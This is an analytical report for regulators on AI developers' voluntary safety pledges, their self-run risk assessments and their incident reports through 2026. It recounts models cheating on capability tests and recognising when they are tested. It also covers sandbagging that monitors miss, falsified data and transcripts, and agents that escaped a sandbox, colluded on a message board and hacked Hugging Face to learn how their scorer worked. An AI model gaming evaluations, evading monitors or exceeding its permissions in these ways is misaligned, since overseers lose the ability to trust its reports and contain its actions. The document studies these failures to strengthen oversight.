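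Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several old ones, and scored four companies for the first time. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information. Comparisons between companies in the same year are more reliable, and they show a large gap. xAI, one of the four newly scored companies, got 14 points in the Stanford index, while Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) puts IBM at 95.

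IBM's results also show how much a company's standing depends on what each study measures. IBM leads this index by a wide margin, but it scored only 53 percent in the White House study and didn't appear on METR's list of safety policies. A company can be very open about its training data and still publish little about dangerous capabilities. A regulator should use the individual indicators that match its concern and ignore the overall rank.

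### Promises that companies rewrote

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. The same companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the clearest. Since 2023, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

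Anthropic argued that a pause by one company wouldn't make the world safer if less careful companies kept going, because they would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish roadmaps of its planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, which gives outsiders more published material than the old pledge did.

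The index's reviewers described the changes across the industry as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The policies don't go that far, since they still call for safeguards, but he is right that the companies have removed the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

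Anthropic's argument has some merit. If four other companies would carry on regardless, a pause by the most careful one might only give them its customers and influence. But the new condition leaves very little of the pledge. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would in a close race. Each company would also decide for itself whether it was ahead.

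OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

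OpenAI's version is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI has to tell the public when it uses the exception. But this kind of exception is easier to trigger than it seems, because a single rival is enough, so the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

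None of these changes broke the frameworks, because the companies had kept the right to revise them. The changes are harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control, since that promise included no exception for competition. The companies could answer that they set the risk limits themselves, and that a model adds little danger if a rival has already released a similar one. Nobody can settle the argument because no official body interprets the Seoul commitments.

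A regulator that wants to rely on a developer's safety framework should keep a dated copy of every version and ask the developer to explain any change before the change takes effect. The regulator could also hold the developer to the version in force when the developer began training a model. Some laws now bind developers to their published frameworks, which gives a developer another reason to weaken the framework before a model reaches a limit set in it.

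### The agreements of 2026

The US government made two new voluntary arrangements with developers in 2026. In June, President Trump ordered a scheme in which officials could examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring). This has an advantage over the 2023 commitments because officials can look at the model itself instead of relying on what the company publishes. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this kind of review for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it, then released it to the public on 9 July.

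Taking part in the scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. In June, the government also restricted Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Hiscott and colleagues write that officials asked the company to limit access, while NDTV reports that the government blocked it from offering the model to foreigners and lifted the ban on 30 June. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay. The scheme itself has no penalty for refusing, and its purpose is national security, so it does little about a company that reports incidents late or misleads its users.

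The White House Accord of 29 September depends much more on the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not.

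The government has no part in those four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint the auditors or specify how they should test. The companies are to work out the standards among themselves, and a breach carries no legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

By December, the accord at least had dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced the following milestones:

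- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting hasn't promised to hold it. The announced milestones also don't include publishing what the auditors find, so a company could meet every date and ignore its auditor's main recommendation without the public knowing.

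The non-binding declaration that Canada joined in November has even less force over developers, since it gave Canada no power to inspect or penalize them. It may help governments agree on what they want from developers, but Canada's experience with OpenAI's promises suggests that governments also need a way to check whether developers comply.

### What happened to the chemical industry's code

Chemical companies tried something similar decades earlier. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that its members had to adopt. But in the programme's first years, members faced no explicit penalty for not following the code.

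King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of a chemical industry self-regulation programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants have to report to the government. Members did not clean up faster, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to take part. King and Lenox concluded that membership gave weak performers a better reputation without making them improve, and that an industry code is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

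The AI industry differs from the chemical industry in ways that could make a voluntary code work better. Six companies can watch one another more easily than a whole industry of chemical manufacturers can, and the companies that signed first in 2023 scored better than those that signed later. But King and Lenox had much better data than anyone who studies AI developers, because the law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. This let them compare members' promises with their emissions. The White House study relied on the companies' own publications, and a similar study of the accord would have to do the same unless a law required all developers to report the same facts.

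The accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by including outside auditors from the start. The chemical industry's association only later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The accord still needs some consequence for a company that disregards its auditor's findings. The White House could create a mild one without new legislation. Its task force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, just after the last milestone. The report could list which of the six companies met each date and which let officials read the audit.

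## How far can a regulator rely on a developer's own risk assessments?

A regulator can usually rely on a developer's self-assessment when it contains bad news, and much less when it concludes that a model is safe to release. In a self-assessment, the developer judges how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient, based on tests it designs or commissions. The safety frameworks described above all depend on this judgement, because a developer applies its strictest safeguards only after deciding that a model needs them.

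### From the list of dangers to the system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough for a reader to follow the process from start to finish. OpenAI published it on 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model.

OpenAI chooses which dangers to measure. Its framework sets danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A danger missing from the list can't trigger the framework's safeguards, so a company has a commercial reason to leave off anything its product does badly. OpenAI admits, for example, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. Difficulty of monitoring isn't one of the three categories, and OpenAI says only that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit".

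OpenAI also sets the thresholds. For a test of virology troubleshooting, it used 31 percent, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 56 percent. No such baseline existed for Critical biological abilities, so OpenAI set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test of these abilities, which involved predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Nobody knows at what score the danger begins, so a company could choose a convenient threshold without lying. A regulator should ask for proof that the company fixed the threshold before it saw the score.

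The company also designs the tests and decides how to score them. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower limit on what Astra can do, since better prompting might bring out more, and a company in a hurry could stop looking. Scoring matters just as much. On 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, Astra got 63 percent, below the 80 percent threshold, but it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI made the cautious choice to count the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent. Otherwise, Astra would have stayed below the threshold on this test.

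The developer also interprets the results. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to do what people intended and stay within its permissions. Six days after the release, the company expanded the card's discussion of the limits of this evidence, emphasizing that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. A company that wants good coverage on launch day has little reason to stress such limits beforehand.

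The release decision is the step most exposed to commercial pressure. OpenAI's leaders make it after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. By then the company has paid for the training, and every week of delay costs it sales.

Finally, the company writes the system card. OpenAI describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report that contains details attackers could use. That is a good reason to withhold those details, but OpenAI alone decides which details attackers could use. A regulator should therefore ask for the internal report.

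### One scoring rule, three answers

In June, METR (2026) showed how much can depend on a single judgement. The group tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

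Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
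| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the tester excludes the four attempts that involved cheating, the model has solved three of six, or 50 percent, and its horizon is exactly 20 hours.

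METR's usual rule makes sense as a measure of useful work, because a model that copies the answer hasn't done the task. But it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. A developer whose framework set a limit at 50 hours could put Sol well below or far above that limit without falsifying any results.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its outside assessment relied partly on the developer's own data.

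### When a model recognises the test

A safety test predicts a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Similarly, an AI model that has learned a lot about AI may detect that a situation looks staged and behave differently, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

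Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

observed rate = *m* × (1 − *r*).

If a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, testers have to divide the rate they observe by 1 − *r* to find the real one. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17 percent. Sol did so in 36 of 100. In 51 percent of Apollo's samples at the maximum effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. At the next setting down, it did so in 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. If Astra recognised half of the tests, its real rate of falsifying data would be 0.34 percent, which is still low. If it recognised 99 percent of them, the real rate would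 be 17 percent.

Apollo can count only the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion. Astra is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI gave the models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra obeyed in 61 percent of medium-length samples and Sol in 16 percent. Britain's AISI also found that Astra can solve much harder maths problems than Sol can without writing any reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

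OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. In a simulation, Astra and Sol each redid the last step of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests, and Sol did so in 2.8 percent. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. This is better evidence than a staged test, though it only compares Astra with Sol on the kind of work OpenAI's own staff do.

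Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack a target because it thinks no one will be hurt. AISI said this might have happened in its test of Astra. But it noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

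A model might hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI had ordered the deception, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did try. A regulator should therefore give a low score on a dangerous-capability test less weight than it would have a year ago.

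### Where insiders and outsiders disagree

Outside testers often confirm a developer's findings, but they also notice things the developer didn't test for. The table compares the developer's findings with the outside testers' findings for three models. The outside findings on Astra come from the system card and from AISI's later announcement.

| Model and question | Developer's finding | Outside finding | Agreement |
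|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: virology | 56% correct, above the threshold for High | SecureBio: 58%, leaving out refused questions | Close |
| GPT-6 Astra: hacking | Critical | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges solved (Sol: 34), but none of the seven hardest | Partial |
| GPT-6 Astra: staying within its permissions | Better than Sol | AISI: more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models | Conflict |
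| GPT-5.6 Sol: improving AI | Not Critical | METR: not Critical, though no robust measurement | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, early version: deception | Serious problems, largely fixed before release | Apollo Research: should not be released | Yes on the early version |

The conflict over permissions matters most, because that kind of failure led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the hacking test involved in that incident and added a target that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in 55 percent of runs and Astra never did. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of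 500.

On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra, AISI announced that the model did this more often than previous OpenAI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* names Sol and GPT-5.5 as the models in the comparison. AISI's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because a model may misbehave in one situation but not in another. OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's findings on Astra in its own card. But a regulator who read only OpenAI's tests would have believed that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect, when which model was safer depended on the situation.

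In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it found so much scheming and deception. Anthropic had also found serious faults in early versions and said it had largely fixed them. Apollo did not test the final version, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account of the fixes.

Outside testers make mistakes too. In July, AISI was testing models in a simulated network when some of them took unauthorised actions on the real internet. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of them by Sol and the rest by another company's models. The programmer Simon Willison reports that most were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that its models had entered real systems during tests. But AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers'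 filters against hacking, so Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising. AISI's test shows what these models may do without safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about the products that customers use.

Outsiders can compare companies better than any developer can. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. A regulator couldn't get such a comparison from two system cards in which each company reports its own tests.

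None of these outsiders had the same access as the developer. Apollo had three days with Astra. It could not read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's. OpenAI had, however, let METR read Sol's reasoning in June. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring. It also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing from its longest hacking runs.

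METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. The same terms applied to its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions on Sol. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. So a regulator can't take the absence of published criticism as proof that outside testers had none.

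### Assessments that cost the company something

OpenAI has twice this year published an assessment that went against its commercial interests. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

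That wording would have allowed OpenAI a more convenient answer. It could have kept Astra at High by noting that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Instead, it relied on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. As a result, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities, and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

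But OpenAI still released Astra two days after the classification, having judged its own safeguards sufficient. Announcing that a model can break into well-protected systems also advertises how capable it is. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the announcement for this reason, but the publicity makes it less damaging to the company than it looks.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model, planned for October, was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its permissions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was also less likely to quit before finishing a task, an improvement customers would have wanted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet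 the bar".

In this case, though, OpenAI's commercial interests partly aligned with safety. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The company was also under intense scrutiny after a summer of incidents. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the standard was because, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes, the original report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse.

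These decisions should raise a regulator's trust, but only modestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candid company flags 90 percent of its dangerous models and a biased one flags 30 percent, and the regulator thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If the company flags a dangerous model, the chance that it is candid rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance that it will fail to flag the next dangerous model falls from 40 to 25 percent. That is an improvement, but no regulator should accept a one-in-four chance of missing a dangerous model.

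### What Boeing checked for the government

Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' assessments for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers choose employees who check on its behalf that new designs meet the safety rules. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that it would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

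The delegated work on Boeing's 737 MAX included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct such a failure within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the transport department's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers did not know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group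 that decides how much training airline pilots need. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 without ending delegation. The new law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that acts without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who does work on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with them. The FAA also can't delegate the assessment of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that its managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

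An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FAA did. Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX without the FAA's certificate, but most AI developers need no certificate to release a model. The FAA also had written safety standards and long experience of how aircraft fail. It still missed a dangerous assumption because the people who knew about it worked for the manufacturer.

### The case for letting developers test themselves

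The strongest argument for self-assessment is that nobody else could do most of the work. OpenAI's staff could read Astra's full reasoning and use years of internal records to build realistic tests. One part of their search for ways around the safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. A regulator that tried to repeat this work would need scarce specialists and a copy of a dangerous model, which someone might steal.

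METR adds that outsiders can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model has become safer or has only learned to evade monitoring, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's systems. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's bad behaviour and shared what it found. A regulator that banned self-assessment would know less about these models than it does now.

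But this is an argument for letting developers run the tests, and they currently do much more, including deciding how much risk the public should bear. That is not a technical question, and developers have no special expertise in answering it. The gap in access is also partly the developer's choice, since OpenAI could have given Apollo three weeks instead of three days. Developers can also miss problems despite their expertise. AISI devised a test that exposed a weakness in Astra in behaviour that OpenAI had specifically worked to improve.

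After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress left most of the testing with Boeing but made the FAA check the assumptions behind it. An AI regulator could do the same by approving a developer's thresholds and scoring rules before testing begins. Where experts disagree about a rule, as they might about how to score cheating, the developer should have to report the result under each version of the rule.

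## Do incident and progress reports match what happened?

Much of what AI developers reported about their incidents in 2026 has proved accurate, but the reports often came late and left out important facts. An incident report is a firm's account of something that went wrong, and a progress report is its periodic account of how far it has carried out promised safety measures. Reading either closely helps a regulator only a little, because the main problem is what the firm didn't notice or didn't include.

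### How more reports can mean fewer incidents

A developer can report an incident only if it detects it, recognises that it is serious and decides to disclose it. The number of reports is therefore

reports = incidents × chance of detection × chance of recognition and disclosure.

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 20 of them, and recognises and discloses 10. The next year it improves its safeguards and its monitoring. It now has 60 incidents, detects 36, and recognises and discloses 27. Reports nearly triple while incidents fall by 40 percent, so a regulator that looks only at the number of reports will think the developer has become much more dangerous.

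To estimate the real number of incidents, the regulator has to divide the number of reports by the chance that the developer detects an incident and by the chance that it reports one it has detected. The regulator usually knows neither. If it receives 27 reports and is confident that the developer reports 75 percent of the incidents it detects, it still needs the detection rate. The real number could be 60 if the developer detects 60 percent of incidents, or 180 if it detects 20 percent. The regulator would learn more by asking what share of training and test runs the developer monitors, and which events staff must report to their managers, than by counting reports.

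The last probability in the formula combines two failures that deserve different treatment. An engineer may see something odd in a log and wrongly decide that it is harmless, or an executive may recognize a problem and keep quiet. The two look the same from outside because neither produces a report.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them communicated with each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in.

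Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model the system used. The company thought someone might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer that had reduced the safeguards for its own test.

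On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. While investigating that alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

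OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the attack, but it found out only a week after the attack ended. It might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion and gone public.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) called its first statement preliminary and added to it on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August it published the technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a separate investigation. The table compares the first statement with what came out later.

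| Question | OpenAI on 21 July | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it? | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems | OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned separate activity (OpenAI, 26 August) |
| Why did the agents attack? | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked (METR and Redwood, 26 August) |
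| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | The second was a research prototype never meant for release (OpenAI, 28 July), and it ran about 95 percent of the agents (METR and Redwood, 26 August) |
| Did the agents use accounts on other services? | Not mentioned | Four accounts on four services (OpenAI, 28 July) |
| Were there earlier warnings? | Not mentioned | Staff saw signs in May and got alerts on 27 June and 5 July (OpenAI, 26 August) |

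The answer on discovery is literally true, but it is the most misleading. The alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and according to the technical report, that activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. A reader would assume from the answer that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the attack itself. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, but gave no dates that would show who knew first.

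The change of motive affects which precautions would work. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, also gives the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. If agents only want the answers, a developer can reduce the danger by keeping the answers off the internet. That would not have stopped these agents, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and wanted to avoid getting caught.

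Facts came out gradually throughout July, and some early reports were too alarming. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, describes how the cloud company Modal Labs first appeared to be another victim. Hugging Face then revised its post to explain that the agents had used an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. A regulator that demands a report within days should expect errors like this and let a firm correct them without penalty, as long as the firm dates each correction. OpenAI dated its updates, so outsiders can now compare them.

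### The warnings before the attack

In its August report, OpenAI described several events that it could have kept to itself:

- **12–13 May:** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. The notes grew into a message board.
- **Around 26 May:** Agents got onto the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of the activity on the message board and instances of the internet access.
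- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the internal service crashed, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it as administrators. OpenAI shut the service down and made repairs.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents were on the internet again.

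OpenAI detected trouble in May, June and early July, but nobody recognised how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. It also concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

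OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, since outsiders could hardly have found out about the decision on 27 June. But it published it 36 days after its first statement. In the meantime, officials deciding how to respond to the attack had no public sign that OpenAI's staff had seen the same kind of behaviour and let the test continue.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the technical report still did not give the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written for the agents. It also contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's report. Withholding some details is sensible in a document about hacking, but the instructions bear directly on how far the agents departed from what people had asked them to do.

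### What METR and Redwood could check

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Many of these agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks. Within hours they found a way to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning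 and collaboration*, adds that some agents joined the attack for other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks, so the first explanation was partly right.

If agents can edit the records that an incident report relies on, a developer may file an honest report that is wrong. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But other agents had gained administrator access to the systems holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the messages in any important way, though they can't rule it out.

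The investigators had much better access than most outsiders get, but OpenAI set the scope. They could not examine whether its safeguards were effective, how far the agents had got into other systems, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their work therefore does not confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May, June and early July. That account is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company. A regulator should be more careful with the report's claim that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, because that claim helps the company. Wijk and colleagues did not test any such claim, though they thought OpenAI's filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

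The investigators' first visit shows why a regulator should not settle for one batch of documents. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It had searched for what it already knew about, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead them. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and by the third visit OpenAI had given them a much larger set. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

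The investigators had six days and over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case Sol missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also played down an incident in which an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

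OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the research. They admit they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

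### OpenAI searches its old runs

After the attack, OpenAI started reviewing its models' past actions, but outsiders found one of the incidents before the company told the public about it. On 4 September, a group of researchers described about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

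OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the event. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

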